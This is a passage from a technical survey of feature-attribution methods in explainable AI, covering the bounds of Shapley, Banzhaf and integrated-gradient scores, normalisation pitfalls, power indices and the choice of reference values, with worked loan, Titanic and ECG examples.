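| Probability output (Shapley value) | Average of $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ over all orderings, with $0\le v\le 1$ | No influence, or influences that cancel | The feature raises the probability from 0 to 1 whenever it joins |
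| Division by the sum | $\lvert a_i\rvert / \sum_j \lvert a_j\rvert$ | The raw score $a_i$ is 0 | Every other raw score is 0 |
| Division by the largest score | $\lvert a_i\rvert / \max_j \lvert a_j\rvert$ | The raw score is 0 | No feature has a larger raw score |
| Learned weight | $\sigma(s_i)$, which multiplies the feature | The network blocks the feature | The feature passes unchanged |
| Logical explanations (Banzhaf index) | Share of the sets containing $i$ that are sufficient only because of $i$ | The prediction never depends on the feature | The feature alone fixes the prediction |

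### The bound on Shapley values

Shapley values can be negative, so their bound runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that $v(S)$ lies between 0 and 1 for every set of features $S$. When feature $i$ joins a set, the output can rise by at most 1 and fall by at most 1, so

$$-1 \le v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) \le 1.$$

The Shapley value is the average of this difference over all $N!$ orderings of the features. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so the Shapley value does too.

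The premise holds for a class probability, because $v(S)$ is then either a model output or a mean of model outputs. Logits are unbounded, so Shapley values computed from them are also unbounded.

The same proof covers the Banzhaf value, which Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, compare with Shapley's. It gives equal weight to all $2^{N-1}$ sets that feature $i$ can join:

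$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values need not sum to the change in the output.

An estimated Shapley value can fall outside the range −1 to 1 when it comes from a regression fitted to a few feature sets. For example, if a model with four features outputs 0 when none or all of them are present, and 1 for each of the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}, the only scores that reproduce these five outputs are 1.5 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. Averaging over a sample of orderings keeps the estimate within the range, because each sampled difference lies between −1 and 1.

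A Shapley value of 0 is also ambiguous. Naudot and colleagues use a three-feature example in which the output is 1 when one or two features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature raises the output by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added last. These effects cancel, so all the Shapley and Banzhaf values are 0 even though the features fully determine the output.

### Integrated gradients can leave the range

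Integrated gradients (IG) has no such bound, even for a probability. Consider

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\sigma\bigl(20(x_1-x_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

with both features between 0 and 1. The sigmoid $\sigma$ is what softmax becomes with two classes, and it turns the difference between their logits into a probability. Let the input be $(1,1)$ and the reference $(0,0)$. The output is 0.5 at both.

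On the straight line between them, $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, so the argument of the sigmoid is always 0. The sigmoid has its steepest slope there, ¼. The gradient is $20\times\tfrac14=5$ for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$ along the whole line, and the IG scores are

$$\text{IG}_1=+5,\qquad \text{IG}_2=-5.$$

Read as changes in probability, these would be 500 percentage points up and 500 down.

The Shapley calculation uses the corners of the square. With only $x_1$ at its input value the output is $\sigma(20)$, practically 1, and with only $x_2$ it is $\sigma(-20)$, practically 0. Averaging over the two orders gives

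$$\phi_1\approx\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(0.5-0)\bigr]=0.5,\qquad \phi_2\approx\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0.5)+(0.5-1)\bigr]=-0.5.$$

Varying $x_1$ while $x_2$ stays at 1 moves the output between about 0 and 0.5. Varying $x_2$ while $x_1$ stays at 1 moves it between 0.5 and about 1, so both features have a CI of about 0.5.

If the steepness is $k$ instead of 20, the IG scores become $\pm k/4$, which grow without limit as $k$ increases, while the Shapley and CI values stay near 0.5 for any large $k$. Completeness doesn't prevent this, since $5-5=0$ is the correct sum. But if all the scores for a probability have the same sign, none can be larger in magnitude than their total, which is at most 1 in magnitude. An IG score can therefore go beyond this range only if another score of the opposite sign offsets it.

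In *CAFE*, Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023) call this effect "attribution score explosion" and give an example with GELU, a common activation function that dips slightly below 0 for negative inputs and flattens out towards 0 as they become more negative. Their small network outputs −0.16 at the reference $(1,1)$. For the input $(2,2)$, IG gives the first feature a score of −5.66 and the second +5.77, although the second feature can raise the output from its reference value by at most 0.16. Their method, CAFE, computes separate positive and negative scores, and a setting controls how much of a cancelled effect they include. At the lowest setting, the second feature's positive score is 0.16. At the highest, both features have a score of size 49.16, so the user needs to know the setting to interpret the scores.

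### Probability scores and logit scores

If the output in the sigmoid example is the logit, $20(x_1-x_2)$, IG and Shapley both give scores of +20 and −20. Their scores for the probability differ tenfold entirely because of the sigmoid.

For two classes, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i},$$

where $z$ is the difference between the logits. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.002 at 0.998. The same slope in the logit therefore gives a gradient about 125 times smaller in the second case. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) raises this problem for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight the last image-like layer of a network. Even with IG, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found, gradients from the flat parts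 of the path can contribute a lot to the final score.

Saturation also distorts comparisons between inputs for complete methods. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a sigmoid whose logit is $x_1+x_2$, with a reference of 0 for both features. At $(50,0)$ the probability has risen from 0.5 to almost 1, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. At $(100,100)$ the probability is again almost 1, but both features share the rise, so each scores 0.25. The first feature's score has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. IG and Shapley values give the same scores as the paper's method, DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the logit to avoid this distortion.

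The choice of which model output to explain can change a score's sign as well as its size. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compute Shapley values for the logit, the probability and the yes/no decision of a model with a logit of $\beta_0+x_1+x_2$ and two independent, normally distributed features with a mean of 0. If $\beta_0=1$, the features have standard deviations of 2 and 1, and both are at their means, then both logit scores are 0, but the paper's formulas give probability scores of about 0.07 and 0.02. Learning that a feature is at its mean leaves the expected logit unchanged but removes uncertainty that had pulled the expected probability towards 0.5.

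Kumar and Chandran then simulated a million cases for each of several settings. The table shows how often two sets of scores disagreed when the standard deviations were 2 and 1.

| Average logit | Outputs compared | Different sign | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Logit and probability | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 0 | Logit and decision | 21.63% | 6.95% |
| 1 | Logit and probability | 10.71% | 5.53% |
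| 1 | Logit and decision | 23.94% | 10.77% |

They recommend explaining the output that the user acts on, which is the decision when a bank accepts or rejects applications and the probability when it estimates default rates. This seems right for a single prediction. The logit is better for comparing the strength of evidence across predictions, although it has no bound.

Whether probabilities or logits work better also depends on the attribution method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that class-activation methods tended to do better on probabilities and integration-based methods on logits, while results for gradient methods fluctuated. The differences narrowed as the number of classes grew.

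### What normalising destroys

Many scores lie between 0 and 1 only because someone rescaled them afterwards. One practical reason to rescale is to combine methods whose raw scores have very different scales, as *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (2022) does with image maps. RISE scores lie between 0 and 1, PolyCAM scores can be any positive number, and SmoothGrad scores are mostly close to 0. Without rescaling, PolyCAM would dominate the combined map.

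Two invented predictions illustrate the drawback of a bounded range. Three features together raise a probability from 0.40 to 0.41 in case A and from 0.40 to 0.90 in case B.

| Feature | Raw score, case A | Raw score, case B | Divided by the sum | Divided by the largest | Min-max scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0 |

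The last three columns are the same for both cases. A doctor who saw only those columns could not tell a prediction that hardly moved from one that moved by 50 percentage points. In the sigmoid example, dividing the absolute scores by their sum gives 0.5 and 0.5 whether the scores are ±5 or ±0.5. These shares of the total absolute score happen to equal the CI values, which are instead shares of the output's range.

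Min-max scaling, $(\lvert a_i\rvert-\min_j\lvert a_j\rvert)/(\max_j\lvert a_j\rvert-\min_j\lvert a_j\rvert)$, also destroys ratios. It gives the weakest feature a 0 regardless of its raw score, so the three-to-one ratio between features 2 and 3 disappears. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies it to the absolute values of every heatmap in a comparison of ten attribution methods. The scaling suits that comparison, which is about where in the image each method's scores fall. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) normalises each image's map separately because some of its evaluation measures use fixed thresholds or noise levels.

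Signed scores need extra care because positive and negative scores may be scaled separately. *AttributionLab* (2023) found raw attributions well above the correct value of 1 in its synthetic tests. It divides positive scores by the largest positive score, and negative scores by the size of the most negative one. The largest positive score therefore always becomes +1 and the most negative always becomes −1, however small they were, so scores of +0.90 and −0.01 become +1 and −1.

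When scores are scaled to a bounded range, one extreme value can also make all the others look alike. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns of this for class activation maps, which show how strongly each image region activates the features linked to a class. If one pixel has a raw score of 100 and the rest have scores from 1 to 5, dividing by the maximum puts the rest between 0.01 and 0.05, where they look equally unimportant.

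Researchers also normalise scores to compare models. *Outraged AI* (2025) trained separate classifiers for different groups and divided each trial's SHAP values by the sum of their absolute values, keeping the signs. The normalised values can show which of four features, such as unfairness or cost, has the largest share of the influence in each group, but not whether a feature moves one group's predictions further than another's.

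*Predicting and Explaining Customer Data Sharing in the Open Banking* (2025) reports SHAP importance as percentages for a model of data outflow and a model of data inflow. The number of interactions in mobile channels accounts for 16.72 percent of the importance in the outflow model and 10.68 percent in the inflow model. If the inflow model's raw scores added up to twice the outflow model's total, the feature would have a greater absolute influence in the inflow model, despite its smaller percentage.

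Normalising before averaging can reverse a global ranking. For each of five methods, *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) divides the absolute scores for a prediction by their sum, then averages these shares across a dataset to rank features. Suppose two features have raw scores of 0.40 and 0.10 in one case, and 0.001 and 0.009 in another. Their average shares are 0.45 and 0.55, which puts the second feature first, although their average raw scores are about 0.20 and 0.05. The features barely changed the output in the second case, but normalising gives that case as much weight as the first. Katakam acknowledges that the averaged ranking is coarser than the individual explanations and measures a different quantity.

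### Learned weights and masks

Some networks scale each input by a weight between 0 and 1, and these weights are sometimes used as importance scores. *CAFO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) does this for recordings from several sensors. Its network turns each sensor's signal into an image and computes a number $s_j$ from it. It then multiplies the image by $a_j=\sigma(s_j)$ before passing it to a standard image classifier. Averaging $a_j$ over all recordings gives the sensor's global importance.

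The size of such a weight has no fixed meaning, because later layers can undo it. If the next layer multiplies the signal by $w$, the output depends only on the product $a_jw$. A weight of 0.9 followed by $w=1$ has the same effect as a weight of 0.18 followed by $w=5$. Two networks can therefore compute the same function while one gives a sensor a score five times as large. A weight of 0.5 is $\sigma(0)$ and does not mean that a sensor is half-important. When Kim and colleagues added irrelevant artificial signals to the data, those signals' weights started near 0.5 and sank to the bottom of the ranking only as training went on.

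The ranking can still be useful. Kim and colleagues tested it by removing sensors and retraining. On data from smart insoles, a classifier using the three top-ranked sensors reached 94 percent accuracy, while one using the three lowest-ranked reached 71 percent. Earlier work had reached 95 percent with all fourteen. But the ranking varied between training runs. Across five runs with the ordinary loss, the rank correlation averaged between 0.21 and 0.41 for the insole data, depending on the classifier, and between −0.14 and 0.06 for a second dataset from armbands. Adding a training term that pushes the sensors' weights apart raised the correlation in seven of the eight combinations of classifier and dataset.

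Attention weights in transformers usually come from a softmax over the words or image patches, so they sum to 1 and shrink as the input grows. A weight of 0.02 is twice the average in a 100-word text and a fifth of the average in a 10-word text. As *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* points out, plain attention also highlights inputs regardless of the output class, so the same weights would have to explain every class.

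A mask works on a trained classifier. In its simplest form, it replaces each feature $x_i$ with $m_ix_i+(1-m_i)x'_i$, so $m_i=1$ keeps the feature and $m_i=0$ substitutes the reference value. An optimiser searches for a mask that preserves the output while keeping as few features as possible. A stronger penalty on kept features pushes more mask values towards 0, so the score depends on the penalty as well as the model. DynaMask, one of the methods Kim and colleagues compare with theirs, fits a separate mask of this kind to each recording.

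### Scores built on logical explanations

Power indices measure how much influence each member of a voting body has. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues apply them to classifiers in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024), partly because they consider Shapley values misleading in some cases. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A feature in a sufficient set is critical if removing it makes the set insufficient. A sufficient set is minimal if every feature in it is critical.

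One of their examples is a classifier that outputs 1 when $x_1$ is true and either $x_2$ is true or both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are. If all four are true, the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {1,3,4}. The indices give the following scores.

| Index | Rule for feature $i$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ and $x_4$, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | Chance that $i$ completes a sufficient set when features join in random order | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 |
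| Banzhaf | Share of the sets containing $i$ for which $i$ is critical | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Holler-Packel | Share of minimal sufficient sets that contain $i$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deegan-Packel | The same, but each set divides its credit equally among its members | 5/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 |
| Responsibility | 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set containing $i$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
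| Johnston | One point per sufficient set, divided among its critical features | 17/6 | 3/2 | 1/3 |

A score of 1 means something different in nearly every row. Under Holler-Packel, $x_1$ scores 1 because it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, even though it cannot secure the prediction alone. A responsibility score of 1 would mean that $x_1$ could secure the prediction alone. The Johnston score exceeds 1, so not all power indices are bounded by 1. The responsibility row follows the stated definition, but the values in the paper's worked example are half as large.

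A bounded range also does not guarantee a sensible ranking of the features. Létoffé and colleagues consider a prediction with the minimal sufficient sets {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. Under the Holler-Packel index, feature 1 scores 1/3 and feature 2 scores 2/3, although feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction and feature 2 does so only together with four others.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, argue that a yes/no test of sufficiency is too coarse, because two insufficient sets can differ in how many class-changing inputs they rule out. In their three-feature example, every pair of features is a minimal sufficient set, so all the indices above treat the features alike. But changing features 1 and 2 yields one input with a different class, changing 1 and 3 yields four, and changing 2 and 3 yields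 two. Their Shapley-based score, calculated from these counts, is 0.83, 0.50 and 1.00 for features 1, 2 and 3. Scores calculated from raw counts can exceed 1, but their software uses proportions.

### What readers may compare

To rank features within one prediction, a reader needs scores that all measure the same stated quantity and keep their order when the calculation is repeated, which for learned weights includes retraining the network. The features also have to be defined and grouped the same way. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that SHAP scores depend on choices such as whether age appears in years or in buckets, and Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groupings of the features.

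Comparing scores as ratios also requires that zero mean none of the quantity and that doubling the quantity double the score. Readers also need to know which output the scores refer to, because the ratio can differ between outputs. In one of the simulations by Kumar and Chandran, the first feature was 5.00 times as important as the second for the logit and 6.41 times as important for the probability.

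Scores can't be compared across inputs if their denominator changes from one input to the next, as it does with normalised scores, or if the reference or the feature ranges change. Logit scores can be comparable across inputs. Naive Bayes adds up a separate log-odds contribution from each feature, and *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves that in the two-class case, with a suitable reference distribution, these contributions differ from the Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for every input. The difference between two inputs' scores for a given feature is therefore the same under both methods.

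A feature's Shapley values for the probabilities of all the classes sum to 0, because the probabilities always sum to 1. A gain for one class therefore appears as a loss for others. Logit scores need not sum to 0. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount depends on a feature, the feature's score changes for every class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's average score over the classes. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) instead explains all the probabilities jointly, with each feature moving the whole distribution from its starting point towards the prediction.

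Scores from two models can be compared only if both models use the same features, reference, ranges and output scale. The output scale matters because doubling all of a model's logits doubles its logit scores without changing any predicted class. For CI, the comparison must use the declared output range of 0 to 1, because the range a model can reach differs between models.

In the table, "yes" means that the comparison is valid for the quantity the score measures, provided these conditions hold.

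| Bounded score | Rank features | Compare ratios | Across inputs | Across classes | Across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI of a probability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value of a probability | Yes, by absolute size | Yes | Yes, as changes in probability | Yes | Yes |
| Score divided by the sum | If the raw score passes | If the raw score passes | Shares only | Shares only | Shares only |
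| Score divided by the largest | If the raw score passes | If the raw score passes | No | No | No |
| Min-max scaled score | If the raw score passes | No | No | No | No |
| Attention weight or learned gate | Only after removal and retraining tests | No | No | No | No |
| Mask value | Only if the order survives a change of penalty | No | No | No | No |
| Shapley-Shubik or Banzhaf index | Yes | Yes | Yes | Predicted class only | Yes |
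| Holler-Packel or Deegan-Packel index | Yes, by share of minimal sufficient sets | Yes | Shares only | Predicted class only | Shares only |

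## How the neutral reference value changes size and sign

Integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values are both complete, meaning that their scores add up to the classifier's output for the input minus its output for the reference. The choice of reference therefore determines the total of the scores. If a classifier gives a passenger a 61 percent chance of survival, the scores must add up to +0.21 when the reference has an output of 0.40, and to −0.29 when it has an output of 0.90.

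A feature that equals its reference value gets a score of 0 from both methods, however heavily the model relies on it. IG multiplies the feature's average gradient by $x_i - x_i'$, which is 0. In the Shapley calculation with a single reference input, adding feature $i$ to a set replaces $x_i'$ with the same number, so the output never changes. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of yes/no features coded 1 and 0. With a reference of all zeros, the absence of something always scores 0, even if that absence decided the prediction. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the same effect in images, where regions with pixel values close to a fixed reference can get scores near 0. For example, most of a black cat would score near 0 if the reference were a black image.

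*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) says the problem arises because no separate input value means "missing". The reference value has to come from the feature's ordinary range, so the network receives the same number whether a zero is real or a placeholder.

### Zero, average, distant and sampled references

Suppose a bank's model uses income and debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1 and evenly spread among applicants. Its logit is

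$$4 \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt} - 0.4,$$

and the bank approves a loan when the logit is above 0, which means a probability above 0.5. An applicant with an income of 0.45 and a debt of 0.55 has a logit of 0.3 and gets the loan. The logit is linear, so IG and Shapley values give the same scores.

| Reference | Income, debt | Logit at reference | Score of income | Score of debt | Sum |
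|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0, 0 | −0.4 | +1.8 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Average applicant | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Most distant applicant | 1, 0 | +3.6 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −3.3 |

All six scores are correct, but they compare the applicant with different reference values. The average applicant earns slightly more and owes slightly less than this applicant, so when the average is the reference, income and debt both count against this applicant, even though the bank approves the loan.

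*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) treats "neutral" as ambiguous, because a reference can be neutral for people, for the data or for the model. People typically consider zero neutral, so the benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025) still uses it by default. A black image also looks empty to people, but Tan notes that it is strong evidence for one class when a classifier separates black images from white ones.

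The average is neutral for the data, and it is zero when the features are standardised. However, it may not resemble any real case. *GANMEX* reports that the average of many photographs often looks like a uniform image because the objects are in different places.

The most distant reference is the training case that differs most from the input, measured by the sum of the absolute differences. It is meant to avoid the zero scores, since few features will match it. However, the reference changes with every input, so two applicants' scores no longer share a starting point. In images, it also contains information about the input, which a reference should not, and Tan shows that the outlines of objects remain visible in it.

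A sampled reference is a set of real cases. The user computes the scores against each case and averages them. A feature whose value matches one case will usually differ from others, so its score is no longer automatically 0. In the loan example, sampling gives the same scores as using the average applicant, but only because the logit is linear. For $f(x) = x^2$ with $x$ evenly spread between 0 and 1, an input of 0.5 scores 0 against the average input and $0.25 - 0.33 = -0.08$ against sampled ones. Izzo and colleagues point out that the amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of draws, and that the user cannot choose the output from which the scores are measured.

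Changing the background sample can also change what the scores measure. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) stresses that a new background dataset changes the distribution behind the scores, so the disagreement is not just estimation error that more sampling would remove. *RelShap* (2026) reasonably adds that drawing the sample from the training data or the full dataset hardly matters if the two have the same distribution. Heavily skewed or manipulated samples do distort the scores. The scores can also depend on how missing values are filled in. According to Sarpong and Commey, drawing them without regard to the features already present gives the same Shapley values as drawing them conditionally on those features only if the features are independent.

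Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) found in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* that, on tabular data, the choice of reference can significantly change how well the scores distinguish more relevant features from less relevant ones. They also found that practitioners often still use simple references, such as a row of zeros.

### A resting heartbeat as the reference

Experts in some fields already have a standard of comparison. Cardiologists judge an electrocardiogram (ECG) against one taken at rest, and no living heart produces a signal of all zeros. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, therefore used recordings of people sitting as the reference for IG. Their network used data from 54 people wearing wireless sensors to identify which of seven activities, from sitting to running, a person was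 doing.

IG subtracts the reference from the input one reading at a time, so the heartbeats in the two recordings have to line up. If a peak in one falls on a flat stretch of the other, the difference is large for reasons unrelated to exercise. Getnet and colleagues showed this with two running segments that started at different points in the heartbeat and got inconsistent scores. They therefore slide the resting signal across the length of one heartbeat and keep the position where its inner product with the target signal is largest in absolute value. Because a running heart beats faster than a resting one, a single shift can still leave later beats in a segment misaligned.

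Getnet and colleagues then divided the interval between one main spike and the next into four equal parts and added up the scores in each. The two middle parts, which roughly cover the T and P waves, almost always scored higher than the two outer parts, which are next to the spikes. The T wave accompanies the recovery of the heart's lower chambers, and the P wave accompanies the contraction of the upper ones. They find the low scores around the spike plausible because exercise changes the spike least.

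A stretch of signal that looks the same at rest and during exercise gets a score near 0 because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is near 0, even if the network needs that stretch, for instance to locate the other waves. The scores show which departures from rest moved the prediction, which is what a cardiologist usually wants to know, but they don't show which parts of the heartbeat the network could do without.

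### A reference at the decision threshold

Izzo and colleagues base the reference on the decision that the model supports. The references above have no fixed relation to that decision. They call an output $\alpha$ neutral if the decision maker's choice depends on whether the prediction lies above or below it. For the bank, $\alpha$ is a probability of 0.5. A lender that rejects anyone with more than a 20 percent risk of default would use 0.2. The reference is an input for which the model's output is $\alpha$, so the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and $\alpha$.

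With more than one continuous feature, infinitely many inputs produce this output, and they give different scores as reference values. Here are three of them for the loan applicant.

| Neutral reference | Income, debt | Score of income | Score of debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching percentiles | 0.40, 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Average debt, lower income | 0.35, 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
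| Nearest to the applicant | 0.39, 0.58 | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.30 |

The sum is the same every time, but debt changes sign. Neutrality fixes the total and leaves the division open.

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice by setting every feature that raises the output to the same quantile $p$ of its distribution, and every feature that lowers the output to quantile $1-p$. At $p=0$ all features have their least favourable values, and at $p=1$ their most favourable. The output changes continuously in between, so it passes through $\alpha$ if the network can produce $\alpha$. The search starts at $p=0$ and raises $p$ in small steps until the output is close enough to $\alpha$. In the loan example it stops at $p=0.4$, with income at the 40th percentile and debt at the 60th, as shown in the first row of the table.

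The rule only works if increasing a given feature always raises the output or always lowers it. This is true of single-layer networks but usually not of deeper ones. Izzo and colleagues therefore rewrite a deep network as a collection of single-layer pieces, with a copy of each hidden unit for every unit it feeds. Working backwards, they use the neutral output to find the last layer's inputs, treat those values as the neutral outputs of the layer before, and repeat until they reach the network's inputs.

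This gives one reference for each piece in the first hidden layer, and the number of pieces is the product of the widths of the hidden layers. Two hidden layers of 20 units each need 400 references, and five need 3.2 million. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The method also doesn't necessarily produce a single "neutral applicant" for a loan officer to look at, because each piece has its own reference.

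They tested the method with $\alpha = 0.5$ on 100 synthetic datasets and one real one. Each synthetic dataset had two classes separated by a non-linear boundary and five independent, normally distributed features, whose importance and direction they drew at random. The real dataset covered 29,351 credit-card clients, with 23 features per client and a label for whether the client defaulted. They used a balanced sample of roughly 300 of these clients to limit the computation needed for retraining.

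One test removed features and tracked the absolute value of the logit, which is 0 when the model is undecided. Only the neutral reference made it fall steadily to 0 on both kinds of data. The important finding is that the fall was steady. It had to end at 0 because a case made up entirely of neutral values has an output of 0.5 by construction.

The other test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), replaced the highest-scoring features of each case with their averages and trained a new network on the altered data. The worse the new network performed, the better the scores had identified useful features. On the synthetic data, the sampled reference did best, followed by zero and the neutral reference, but on the credit-card data the neutral reference did best.

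| Reference, credit-card data | ROAR score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 14.28 |
| Sampled | 14.52 |
| Most distant | 14.52 |
| Zero | 14.95 |
| Random removal, without scores | 15.15 |
| Average | 15.29 |

The neutral reference outperformed the sampled one by less than 2 percent, and Izzo and colleagues conclude that the two rank features about equally well. The case for the neutral reference therefore rests on its scores adding up to the distance between the model's output and the decision threshold. Someone refused a loan can see how far each feature moved the application from the bank's threshold.

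Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also recommend a reference on the decision boundary, but at the point closest to the input, provided it lies within the range of the real data. Their algorithm moves an input towards randomly chosen cases of the opposite class, taking smaller steps as the output nears 0.5. They tested it only on synthetic data, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. In their examples, all the IG scores were positive when the reference was the nearest boundary point, but some were negative with other references.

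They regard the positive scores as an advantage because the signs become unambiguous. But the shortest line from a flat boundary to the input runs parallel to the gradient, so each feature's difference from the reference has the same sign as its gradient, and the product of the two cannot be negative. This reference therefore cannot show which features counted against the decision. In a linear model the scores are proportional to the squared weights, which is why income gets four times the score of debt in the last row of the loan table. The nearest point also depends on the units. For example, it changes if income is measured in thousands of euros instead of single euros.

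### Contextual influence

Contextual influence needs no reference input. It is calculated from contextual importance (CI) and contextual utility (CU):

$$\phi_i = \text{CI}_i \times (\text{CU}_i - r).$$

Like CI and CU, the reference $r$ lies between 0 and 1, so the influence always lies between $-r$ and $1-r$. Putting in the definitions of CI and CU gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - \bigl[y^{\min}_i + r\,(y^{\max}_i - y^{\min}_i)\bigr]}{\text{MAX}-\text{MIN}}.$$

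For a probability, the influence is the present output minus a reference output, which lies a fraction $r$ of the way up the feature's interval. Each feature has its own interval and so its own reference output. The influences need not sum to any particular value.

In the 2023 paper on importance and influence, Främling first defines $r$ as the feature's expected utility and then replaces it with a constant 0.5. Every feature's utility runs from 0 to 1, so 0.5 can mean "averagely good/bad" for all of them. Unlike the average that Shapley values use, this constant doesn't change with the model or dataset. The fixed range also lets a reader judge whether a single influence is large without seeing the others.

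The paper's example is again the eight-year-old boy on the Titanic, for whom a random forest predicted a 63.6 percent chance of survival. The fare had a CI of 0.210 and a CU of 0.373. For the same boy and model, its influence is $0.210 \times (0.373 - 0.5) = -0.027$ with $r = 0.5$ and $0.210 \times (0.373 - 0.3) = +0.015$ with $r = 0.3$. The next table applies the formula to all seven features.

| Feature | CI | CU | Influence, $r=0.5$ | Influence, $r=0.3$ | Printed in the 2023 paper |
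|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.637 | 0.899 | +0.254 | +0.382 | +0.508 |
| Sex | 0.334 | 0 | −0.167 | −0.100 | −0.334 |
| Siblings or spouse aboard | 0.256 | 0.992 | +0.126 | +0.177 | +0.252 |
| Parents or children aboard | 0.244 | 0.332 | −0.041 | +0.008 | −0.244 |
| Class | 0.212 | 0.698 | +0.042 | +0.084 | +0.084 |
| Fare | 0.210 | 0.373 | −0.027 | +0.015 | −0.060 |
| Port of embarkation | 0.074 | 1 | +0.037 | +0.052 | +0.074 |

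Only features whose CU lies between the two references change sign. The size of every feature's influence changes in proportion to its CI, which can change how the features rank. Sex, for example, falls from the second-largest influence at a reference of 0.5 to the third-largest at 0.3.

The printed influences are about twice what the formula gives with $r=0.5$, except that the influence of parents or children is about six times as large. The paper's results for the Adult income dataset are also roughly doubled, while those for its two test functions match the formula. Främling gives no reason, but the doubling may have been intended to stretch the range to between −1 and 1. The printed influences of age in the Titanic data (0.508) and marital status in the Adult data (0.520) exceed the stated maximum of 0.5. Readers should recompute the influences from CI and CU before comparing them with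 other scores.

The Python package py-ciu uses $r = 0.5$ by default. In the package's Titanic example, Främling instead sets $r$ to the average survival probability, 0.404, to use the same reference as SHAP. However, SHAP measures from an output of 0.404, while $r = 0.404$ marks a point 40.4 percent of the way up an interval of outputs. For the fare in the table, that interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.77, so the reference is an output of about 0.64.

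A feature has zero influence when its CU equals $r$, whatever the value of $r$, just as IG gives 0 to a feature that equals its reference value. Främling calls an explanation in which every influence is zero a "null explanation" and recommends plotting CI and CU together to avoid it.

### When 0.5 is not neutral

The middle of a feature's utility range need not be its average utility. For example, suppose both features in the function from the section on CIU, $\tfrac12(\sqrt{x_1} + x_2^2)$, are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and consider a typical case at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Both features have a CI of 0.5. Their CUs are 0.71 and 0.25, so with $r=0.5$ their influences are +0.10 and −0.13. Measured from each feature's expected utility, which is 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$, the influences shrink to +0.02 and −0.04, which are also the Shapley values. Using $r=0.5$ therefore makes a typical case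 appear to have one clear strength and one clear weakness.

The effect of a constant reference value also depends on the data. In the earlier income example, adding one very rich person to the dataset changed an applicant's CI from 0.40 to 0.80 and CU from 0.75 to 0.375. With $r=0.5$, the influence of the applicant's income falls from +0.10 to −0.10, even though the model, the applicant and the reference value are unchanged.

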